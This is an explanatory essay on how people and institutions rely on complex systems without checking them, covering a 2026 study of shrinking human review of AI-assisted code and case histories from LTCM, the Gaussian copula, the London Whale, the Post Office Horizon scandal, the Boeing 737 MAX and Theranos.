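At many software companies, a developer submits each change to the code as a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had called for doubling output with the help of AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and review also changed.

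| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so for every 100 at the start, there were about 310 by the end. Of these, the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99. The number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose more slowly than the total, from about 39 to 65.

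Heavier workloads and automation seem to explain this better than earned trust or lost vigilance. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review, and the company began approving some changes automatically. Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval or closure.

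The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, but this does not establish that the company could safely do with less review, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it. If the share of faulty changes doubled while the chance of noticing each fault halved, the number of reversals would stay the same. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss some defects and would not show whether the code was becoming harder to maintain. They interpret the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

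The study also cannot show how much of the change in review was due to AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing each developer's output before and after adoption, but the review figures describe one company over a period when many things changed at once.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows how a simple comparison can mislead. It examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it seems to have come from a few very prolific people. For the group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in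 use, compared with about 80% for pull requests in general. It later fell below 30%, so their earlier habits cannot fully explain the low rate.

A company could test its reviewers by planting faults in pull requests written with and without AI, as a hospital could test its doctors. If reviewers caught as many faults as before while spending less time, the company would have good reason to think lighter review was safe.

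## Case histories from finance

Financial firms relied on complex models built by distinguished people long before hospitals did. Some of these models failed so badly that governments and banks investigated, and the investigators had a level of access to emails, trading records and staff that experimenters rarely get. A good case history can therefore trace how a fault arose, who could have noticed it and why they did not. A single case can also disprove a claim that something never happens, such as the claim that Nobel laureates' funds never collapse.

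Published cases can still give a false picture of how often such failures happen. Suppose famous economists run 50 funds, of which 2 collapse, and other people run 1,000, of which 100 collapse. If writers cover both of the economists' collapses and only one of the others, two-thirds of the published cases will involve famous economists, even though their funds failed less than half as often (4% compared with 10%). Hindsight can also make everything a failed firm did look like a cause of its collapse, including habits it shared with firms that survived. The most useful cases include a comparison, such as a lender that turned the fund down or an old model the bank could run beside the new one.

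### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund (a private fund for institutions and wealthy people) founded in 1994. Its partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who had helped create the modern theory of option prices, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Merton and Scholes were already famous, but many lenders had agreed terms with the fund before the two won the Nobel memorial prize in October 1997.

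The fund made many "convergence trades". Two government bonds might promise almost the same payments, but one might be slightly cheaper because fewer people trade it. The fund would buy the cheaper bond, borrow and sell the more expensive one, then wait for the prices to converge. A general change in interest rates would affect both bonds about equally, so the main danger was that the gap would widen. The profit on each trade was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to trade on a huge scale.

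This worked very well at first. After fees, the fund returned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20% in 1997, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), a report by the heads of four American financial authorities. At the end of 1997 the fund gave $2.7 billion back to its investors, which cut its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) from about $7.5 billion to $4.8 billion. But it apparently kept its positions the same size. If it had about $125 billion of assets throughout, its leverage (the ratio of assets to capital) rose from about 17 to 26.

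In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily traded assets, and the gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow grew wider. Its capital had already fallen to $4.1 billion by the end of July, and it dropped to $2.3 billion by the end of August. By late September the fund was days from default. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted talks at which 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. At that price, the original owners' remaining 10% was worth $400 million, less than a tenth of what they had in January.

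A fund can lose so much so quickly because of leverage. If its assets are 25 times its capital, a 4% fall in the assets wipes out the capital. The table starts with $100 of assets and $4 of capital.

| Fall in asset values | Assets left | Capital left | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $4 | 25 |
| 1% | $99 | $3 | 33 |
| 2% | $98 | $2 | 49 |
| 3% | $97 | $1 | 97 |
| 4% | $96 | $0 | No capital left |

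Leverage rises as the fund loses money, even if it buys nothing. To bring leverage back to 25 after the first 1% fall, the fund would have to sell almost a quarter of its assets, reducing them from $99 to $75, probably while prices were falling.

The table simplifies LTCM's position because the fund offset many of its purchases with sales of borrowed securities. The fund held over $50 billion of securities and had sold short a similar amount. If the securities it owned had fallen by 2% relative to those it had sold, it would have lost about $1 billion, or a fifth of its January capital. It also held derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices) with a face value of about $1.4 trillion, which this measure of leverage leaves out.

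### Model error, leverage or crowded trades

LTCM's models clearly underestimated how much it could lose. The fund had maintained that its positions were about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In August 1998, an exceptionally bad month for shares, the index fell by about 15% and LTCM lost 44% of its capital. The President's Working Group found two main errors. The models relied on data from calmer years, and they treated losses in different countries as largely unrelated, even though LTCM was making much the same bet in all of them.

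A fund can survive a wrong model if it keeps enough capital to absorb the losses. If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion it returned to investors and lost the same $4.4 billion, it would still have had about $3.1 billion and might have survived. The partners chose to return the money, but they may have thought it was safe because of their models. In that case, it is hard to separate the models' errors from the partners' decision as causes of the collapse.

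The third explanation is that too many firms held the same trades. When several of them had to sell at once, the sales widened the price gaps and forced further sales. MacKenzie (2003), in *Long-Term Capital Management and the Sociology of Arbitrage*, argued that other firms had imitated LTCM and that the overlap between their positions explained the crisis better than blind faith in models did. *Banks' Interactions with Highly Leveraged Institutions* (Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, 1999), a report by an international group of bank supervisors, gives this some support, since it found that lenders had been keen to learn about LTCM's strategies. The firms that rescued the fund later made a modest profit, which suggests that many of the trades would have made money for an owner who could wait.

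These explanations are compatible. The models left out what would happen if everyone sold, and LTCM was too highly leveraged to wait for prices to recover. More accurate bond valuations would not have helped much, because the fund's valuations were probably not its worst mistake.

### Whether lenders checked less because of the partners' reputation

The official reports agree that lenders asked LTCM for too little information. Lenders saw its balance sheet and income statements, but not where its risks were concentrated. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, says regulators believed that the fund had benefited from a "halo" effect, in which lenders seemed to rely on the partners' credentials instead of ordinary credit analysis.

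The best evidence comes from the Basle Committee, because it compared different borrowers. Banks relied on much less information for hedge funds and similar borrowers than for their other customers. Smaller and newer funds tended to provide better information than large, established ones. Banks also tended to give higher internal credit ratings to funds that were large and had well-known principals and a good record. Established funds could often borrow without the extra collateral that lower-rated ones had to post. Banks could typically end their contracts with a fund if its value fell by about 20%, but some of the largest funds had negotiated thresholds of 40 to 50%.

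This pattern could arise because reputation reduced checking, or because large customers had more bargaining power. Business with LTCM was profitable, banks were competing for it, and several good years had made lenders less careful in general. According to GAO, examiners found after the crisis that lenders had also been lax with other highly leveraged customers, most of which had no Nobel laureates. Lenders also held collateral against what LTCM owed them at the time, which gave them some reason to think they could do without the details. It was a poor reason, because they might have had to sell the collateral in a falling market.

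Some firms refused to do business with LTCM because, according to LTCM's own officials, they thought it would not tell them enough about its strategies. So the partners' reputation did not persuade everyone, and lenders could have recognised the problem at the time. The reports do not show whether the firms that refused also turned away obscure funds that disclosed as little.

The reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because GAO drew on the other two and all three share much of their evidence. Endorsements from experts who consult each other have the same weakness. The lenders also had a reason to blame their mistake on reputation, since it is less embarrassing to say they trusted two Nobel laureates than to say they wanted the fees. Reputation probably did lead them to check less, but nobody has shown how much less.

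More information would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. In March 1998 LTCM sent the regulator of American futures markets a report that showed its leverage and its large derivatives positions, and the regulator found nothing in it to question.

### The Gaussian copula

The 2008 financial crisis involved a far more widely used model. Banks had bundled thousands of mortgages into pools and sold claims on the payments in layers called tranches. Losses hit the junior tranche first, then the middle ones, and reached the senior tranche only after wiping out the others. The senior tranche could therefore be a very safe investment even when the mortgages were fairly risky, as long as not too many borrowers defaulted together.

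The risk to the senior tranche depends heavily on default correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default at the same time. David Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, proposed a convenient way to model this, using a formula called the Gaussian copula. A copula is a rule for combining separate probabilities into a joint one. In the simplest version, each mortgage gets a hidden score:

*z* = √*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *e*

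*M* stands for conditions that affect every borrower, such as house prices, and *e* for one borrower's own luck, such as losing a job. Both follow a bell curve. A borrower defaults if *z* falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to give each borrower the right chance of default. The correlation, *ρ*, determines how much the borrowers' fortunes move together, from 0, where only individual luck matters, to 1, where either everyone defaults or nobody does.

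Suppose a very large pool contains mortgages of equal size, each with a 5% chance of default, and the lender recovers nothing from a defaulted mortgage. The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the borrowers default.

| Correlation, *ρ* | Average share of borrowers who default | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 2.3% |
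| 0.30 | 5% | 4.3% |

The average number of defaults is the same in every row, so an analyst who checked only that average would miss that the senior tranche is about 200 times as likely to lose money in the third row as in the first. To estimate the correlation well, she would need data from several national housing slumps, but American house prices had not fallen sharply across the whole country since the 1930s.

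Banks also bought middle tranches from many pools, bundled them and divided the bundle into new tranches, a product called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). This added less diversification than it appeared to, because each pool already contained thousands of borrowers, whose individual bad luck had largely averaged out. The main remaining risk was a general fall in house prices, which would hit the middle tranches of all the pools at once.

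The formula became notorious after 2008, but a good estimate of correlation would not have prevented the losses by itself. In the example with a correlation of 0.10, raising each borrower's chance of default from 5% to 8% raises the senior tranche's risk from 0.4% to 2.8%, a slightly larger increase than doubling the correlation causes. Lenders had been giving mortgages to people who were less and less likely to repay them, so underestimating the chance of default was probably just as important as underestimating the correlation. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) makes the general point that small errors in either number can greatly affect the safest-looking tranches.

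### The rating agencies

Most investors never examined these models and relied on credit ratings, the highest of which is AAA. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, the rating agency Moody's gave this rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006. Regulations and investment rules often required a high rating, so many buyers treated it as permission to buy and had little reason to investigate further.

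The banks that issued the securities chose the agencies and paid them, much as the factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave the same corporate bonds in the 1970s. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors and gave lower ratings than Moody's, which was already charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match.

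That is stronger evidence than a case history of the crisis could provide, because Moody's did not change how it was paid and so provides a comparison. But the results do not establish which ratings were more accurate. Standard & Poor's could have been too harsh before the change rather than too lenient after it. Its ratings rose mainly for bonds whose issuers paid higher fees or had weaker credit, which makes leniency the more likely explanation.

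Bad models only partly explain the CDO ratings, because people also overruled the models in the issuers' favour. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model implied. The CDOs with the biggest adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. An investor who knew only that the agency had a sophisticated model would not have known how much the model had influenced the rating.

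### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies repay their debts. Its chief investment office made the trades, and the press called the trader behind them "the London Whale" because his positions were so large. The bank had a strong reputation for managing risk.

One of the bank's main measures of risk was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. If VaR at the 95% level is $100 million, losses should exceed $100 million on about one day in twenty. VaR does not measure how far above $100 million those losses could go. In January 2012 the unit's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit, according to a Senate investigation. At the end of that month the bank approved a new model for the unit, which produced a much lower estimate of risk.

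In May the bank returned to its old model. It restated the unit's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It's Time to Kill VaR* (2012). The portfolio was the same in both calculations, so the difference came entirely from the choice of model.

The bank's own review, published in January 2013, described a spreadsheet formula error that lowered the VaR, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). Forensic Legibility's *Case 088* explains that the formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided it by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved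 every change that passed through the formula and made the market look half as volatile.

Several people had a chance to prevent this. The employee who built the model had never developed a VaR model before and did not get enough support, according to the bank's review, quoted by Henrico Dolfing (2024). The reviewers relied on limited back-testing (comparing a model's past estimates with actual gains and losses) and did not compare the new model's results with those of the existing one. The bank approved the model even though, according to ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013), the reviewers had noticed that staff ran it by hand in spreadsheets and had called this process "error prone".

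The modeller also worked for the traders whose risk the model measured. This arrangement did not break the bank's rules, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which summarises the Senate's findings. A week before the approval, his boss emailed him to "keep the pressure on" the reviewers. The bank's later review found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the model's flaws, according to Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*.

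The bank's account deserves some caution because managers wrote it about their own company. A committee of its board agreed with the substance, but JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) acknowledges that regulators and others might view the facts differently. An arithmetic error is also convenient to blame. People chose the trades, and the bank might have lost billions even with a perfect VaR model. The error mainly removed a warning. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), an earlier summary, was more direct about the people involved and described the unit's judgement, execution and escalation of problems as poor.

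The mistake was simple enough for a schoolchild to find with a calculator. But such errors are harder to spot in an elaborate model, and people may expect a new model's output to differ from the old one's for good reasons. Running both models on the same portfolio would have revealed the difference, though someone would still have had to find out which was right. A hospital that replaces its sepsis model can likewise run both versions on the same patients and examine the cases where they disagree.

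### Whether sophistication itself did harm

None of these cases shows what would have happened with simpler methods. Better evidence comes from the rules on how much capital banks must hold. The simplest rules set the minimum as a share of a bank's total assets. More complex rules require more capital for riskier assets, and since 2007 regulators have let many large banks estimate these risks with their own models.

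Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the change in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules at the same time. In an early version of the study, borrowers defaulted 0.5 to 1 percentage points more often than the banks' models had predicted. Loans under the new system had higher default rates than loans under the old one, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them.

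The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky and that the low estimates were not just honest mistakes. Underreporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it. The models gave banks a way to reduce their capital that supervisors found hard to detect. Complexity was harmful here largely because the people using the models benefited from low estimates. The same models might have worked well if a bank had used them only to decide whom to lend to.

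Complexity can also do harm when nobody is cheating. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 methods of choosing investments with the simple rule of putting the same amount into each. None of the 14 did consistently better across seven datasets. The standard sophisticated method requires estimates of each asset's average return and volatility, and of how each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets that makes 350 estimates, and errors in them lead to bad choices. The researchers calculated that, with assets like American shares, an investor would need about 250 years of monthly data for 25 assets, and about 500 years for 50, before this method could be expected to beat the equal split.

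Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, applied this idea to regulation in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the frisbee stays at a roughly constant angle in its view. International capital rules, by contrast, had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600. In Haldane and Madouros's sample of about 100 of the world's largest banks before the 2008 crisis, a simple ratio of capital to assets helped predict which banks would fail, while the official ratio, which weighted assets by risk, did not do so reliably.

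This comparison is useful, but it covers only one crisis, in which the assets that the rules treated as safest turned out to be dangerous. The result might differ in a crisis that started with assets everyone knew were risky. LTCM is a counterexample. GAO compared the fund's leverage with that of four large securities firms in 1998.

| Firm | Assets for each dollar of capital |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $34 |
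| Merrill Lynch | $30 |
| LTCM | $28 |
| Lehman Brothers | $28 |
| Morgan Stanley Dean Witter | $22 |

A regulator who used only this ratio would have worried more about Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch than about LTCM. The securities firms held less volatile assets and had other sources of income, but the ratio measures neither. The regulator would have needed a more complex measure to single out LTCM as the one about to fail.

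Banks can also game simple rules. The first international capital rules required no capital for a promise to lend that lasted a year or less, so banks offered 364-day promises. A limit on total leverage treats a government bond and a speculative loan alike, which encourages banks to choose the loan because it pays more. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang found in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* that European banks affected by such a limit took slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it.

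Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) argue in *In Defense of Optimization* that the sophisticated methods did worse than equal portfolios because researchers gave them only short stretches of recent data. With longer histories, optimised portfolios usually beat equal ones. Like DeMiguel and colleagues, they blame poor estimates, but the two groups disagree about how much data an investor needs in practice.

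Sophistication is most dangerous where data are scarce, conditions change, or the people using the model profit from a particular answer. The hurricane forecasts were much safer to rely on because thousands of them had been scored and nobody could misrepresent a storm's track. A regulator could use a simple rule as a backstop for a complex one, as bank regulators now do with leverage limits. A bank would then have to get around both rules, and a large gap between their results would be a reason to investigate.

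### Effective challenge

American bank regulators expect somebody to question a bank's models, and call this "effective challenge". The current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026. It replaces SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that many articles still cite. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that the agencies have rescinded their earlier guidance.

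Effective challenge means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to make others act. A reviewer who lacks any of these may produce a report that only looks like a check. In the JPMorgan case, the reviewers knew enough to call the process error prone, but they seem to have lacked the independence to resist the traders' pressure, or the standing to delay the model until someone automated the process.

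The 2011 letter containing this principle had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan approved its model, so having the right principle in writing was not enough. An overseer could test whether challenge is effective by asking how many models the reviewers rejected or changed in the past year, and what happened when a profitable part of the business objected.

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before anyone has validated it, if the bank takes extra care, such as by limiting the model's use. This exception is sensible in a real emergency, but it could be misused, since the traders at JPMorgan would also have called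 their need urgent.

The guidance does not count simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet as a model. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would still qualify because it used statistical theory to estimate losses. But a spreadsheet that only prepared data for a model could fall outside the definition, so a bank that followed the guidance narrowly might check the model's statistics without checking that spreadsheet for similar mistakes.

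When a bank buys a model, the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. Under the guidance, the bank should still learn how the model works and how well it performs, and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes, even if the vendor is famous. Hospitals that buy sepsis models could adopt the same rule.

The guidance covers traditional statistical models and some AI, but leaves out AI agents and generative AI, such as language models, because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for information about these systems, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). For now, a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications has to decide for itself who should challenge the model, and whether that person can stop the bank from using it.

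## Case histories from courts, aviation and medicine

JPMorgan's spreadsheet error mainly cost the bank money. When three other systems failed, innocent people went to prison, 346 airline passengers and crew died, and patients got unreliable blood test results. Famous failures like these can show what was opaque and to whom, what people relied on instead of checking, who raised doubts, and what finally exposed the fault, though they can't show how often systems fail.

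### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon is an accounting system that the computer company Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, used it to record sales, payments and cash deliveries. Horizon then calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office usually told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference.

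A software error in Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015, a user at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland entered an £8,000 cash transfer. When the screen failed to clear, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The branch had received £8,000, but Horizon showed £32,000, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short.

The Post Office could prosecute people itself, without going through the police or the state's prosecutors. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015. The statutory inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

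Horizon was much more opaque to sub-postmasters than to Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters could see their own screens but not Fujitsu's records of known errors, and most did not know that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. They wrote in their notes that it might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures.

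### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), section 69 of a 1984 act allowed a computer's record as evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Once a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable.

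According to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), the Law Commission based its wording on an older presumption about "mechanical instruments" and made clear that this included computers. The comparison was poor. A broken clock usually keeps showing the wrong time, so its owner will notice, but a program can process thousands of sales correctly and fail only when someone presses a key twice at the wrong moment.

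The Law Commission also assumed that defendants could manage the burden of producing evidence. Barrister Magazine's *Evidence from computers* argues that the burden is too heavy in practice and often impossible to meet. Sub-postmasters needed evidence of a fault to challenge Horizon, but most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's records, and to get it they had to know what to ask for.

Even if a computer is almost always right, it may often be wrong in the cases that reach a court. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce one set of accounts a month, or 144,000 sets a year. If a bug creates a large false shortfall in one set in 10,000, there will be about 14 false shortfalls a year. If sub-postmasters steal similar amounts equally often, there will also be about 14 real ones. Horizon would get about 99.99% of the accounts right, but about half the people whose accounts showed large shortfalls would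 be innocent. These rates are invented, but a court would need to estimate the real ones before it could treat a shortfall as good evidence of theft.

### Experts from the supplier

Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, stood trial in 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000. Her defence had its own computer expert, who struggled to get the data he wanted. The prosecution relied on Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon for years. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

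In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had known about bugs but left them out of his expert evidence. He advised the Post Office not to use Jenkins as an expert again. Convicted sub-postmasters did not see this advice until 2020. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood an expert witness's duties to the court.

Jenkins had real expertise in exactly the task at hand, unlike a famous economist recommending a blood test. But he worked for the company whose product was in question, and the defence's expert did not have the same access to that product. Goldman's advice to consider an expert's interests would have helped the jury more than checking his qualifications.

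Sub-postmasters disputed Horizon's figures from the beginning, and the trade magazine Computer Weekly reported seven of their cases in 2009. The Post Office hired independent accountants, who also raised concerns, and ended their work in 2015. The decisive evidence came only when 555 claimants sued and obtained Fujitsu's internal records. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls many times. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

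### What has changed since

The inquiry has not yet fully explained who knew what. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. In July 2026 the inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that he was still some months from finishing the other five volumes, which cover Horizon's history and will appear together. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for those volumes before recommending any criminal charges.

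The presumption also seems to have survived. In March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed replacing it. Under their amendment, courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that they withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. One of them, Lord Arbuthnot, pointed out that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and their criminal courts still function.

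In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the Lords. The next amendments, in force since October, do not change the rules on expert evidence and hearsay, so the draft changes have apparently not taken effect.

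The committee's worry is reasonable, because nearly every modern prosecution includes computer evidence. But the Lords' amendment largely avoided the problem by requiring proof only when someone had reasonable grounds for a challenge. Access to the system is the harder problem. According to Westminster Brief, Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could argue that a system had made a mistake without proper access to it. A right to challenge Horizon would have helped Misra little without a right to see Fujitsu's error records.

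AI makes reform more urgent. Researchers at PROBabLE Futures, a project on AI in criminal justice, consider both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because police now use systems whose outputs are uncertain even when the software works as designed. A face-matching program can run without a fault and still pick the wrong person. A court should therefore ask both whether such a program malfunctioned and how often it is wrong.

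American courts have not settled how to treat machine-generated evidence. The proposed federal Rule 707 would hold some of it to the standards for human experts when no expert presents it. In May 2026 the committee responsible postponed its decision so it could study the proposal further, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

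Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose was already pointing steeply upwards, the engines tended to push it up further. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counteract this. The company wanted the MAX to handle like its predecessor, partly so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training.

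A small vane on the side of the nose measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds by tilting the horizontal tail. The pilot could reverse the movement with a switch. If the vane still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

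The plane had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, a vane on a Lion Air MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS was not the only cause, as the Indonesian investigators also criticised the plane's maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died in the crash.

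Using both vanes would have been much safer. If each vane gave a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000, MCAS would get bad data that often when relying on only one. With two, the software could switch itself off whenever they disagreed, and it would act on bad data only if both failed in the same way. If failures were independent, that would happen on fewer than one flight in 10 billion. Boeing later made a similar change, so MCAS now compares the vanes. It also acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and it cannot overpower the pilot.

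### How the fault passed certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. These employees represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays and manages them. By November 2016, Boeing's own unit was responsible for 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. A sensible reason to delegate is that Boeing's engineers know its planes better than the FAA does. Jenkins likewise knew more about Horizon than any independent expert.

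In September 2020 the transport committee of the House of Representatives published its investigation into what went wrong. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane, but they did not change the design.

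MCAS also became more powerful during development. The original version could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and acted only if a second type of sensor also detected unusual forces on the plane. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the requirement for a second type of sensor and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA group that decided on pilot training did not know about these changes when it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the group. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors did not charge the other.

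The failure was mainly one of disclosure and review, since none of this was too complex to understand. A competent reviewer could have read a one-page description of MCAS and asked what would happen if the vane failed. But the information was scattered across documents and offices, and an international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood how MCAS had changed.

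Disclosure alone was not enough. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to the problem. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that an unmodified MCAS could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of roughly 45 years, or one every three years. The FAA left the MAX in service while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

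### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. The company said it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014. Its own device, the Edison, performed only about a dozen kinds of test for patients. Staff ran the rest on other companies' machines, some of which they had altered to work with small samples.

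Theranos had published no study comparing its results with those of ordinary laboratories. Its board included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger and the former defence secretary William Perry, but hardly anyone who knew about laboratory testing. Famous names could make the same claims more persuasive, as with the laureate's name in the peer-review experiment, but these directors had neither the training nor the data to judge the Edison, the company's blood-testing device.

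Several potential partners did ask for proof, with different results.

| Company | What it asked | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | A scientist put technical questions to Theranos and found the answers evasive | Declined to pursue the technology |
| Walgreens | A consultant asked to see the laboratory and to compare results with another laboratory's | Went ahead after Theranos refused |
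| Safeway | Executives questioned delays and odd results among its own employees | Spent about $350 million on clinics that never offered the tests to the public |

John Carreyrou, who investigated Theranos for The Wall Street Journal, reported that Walgreens feared losing the deal to its rival CVS. Walgreens went on to offer the tests in about 40 shops. The consultant had proposed the right check, and Theranos's refusal should have counted heavily against it, because a company with an accurate device would have gained a great deal from passing.

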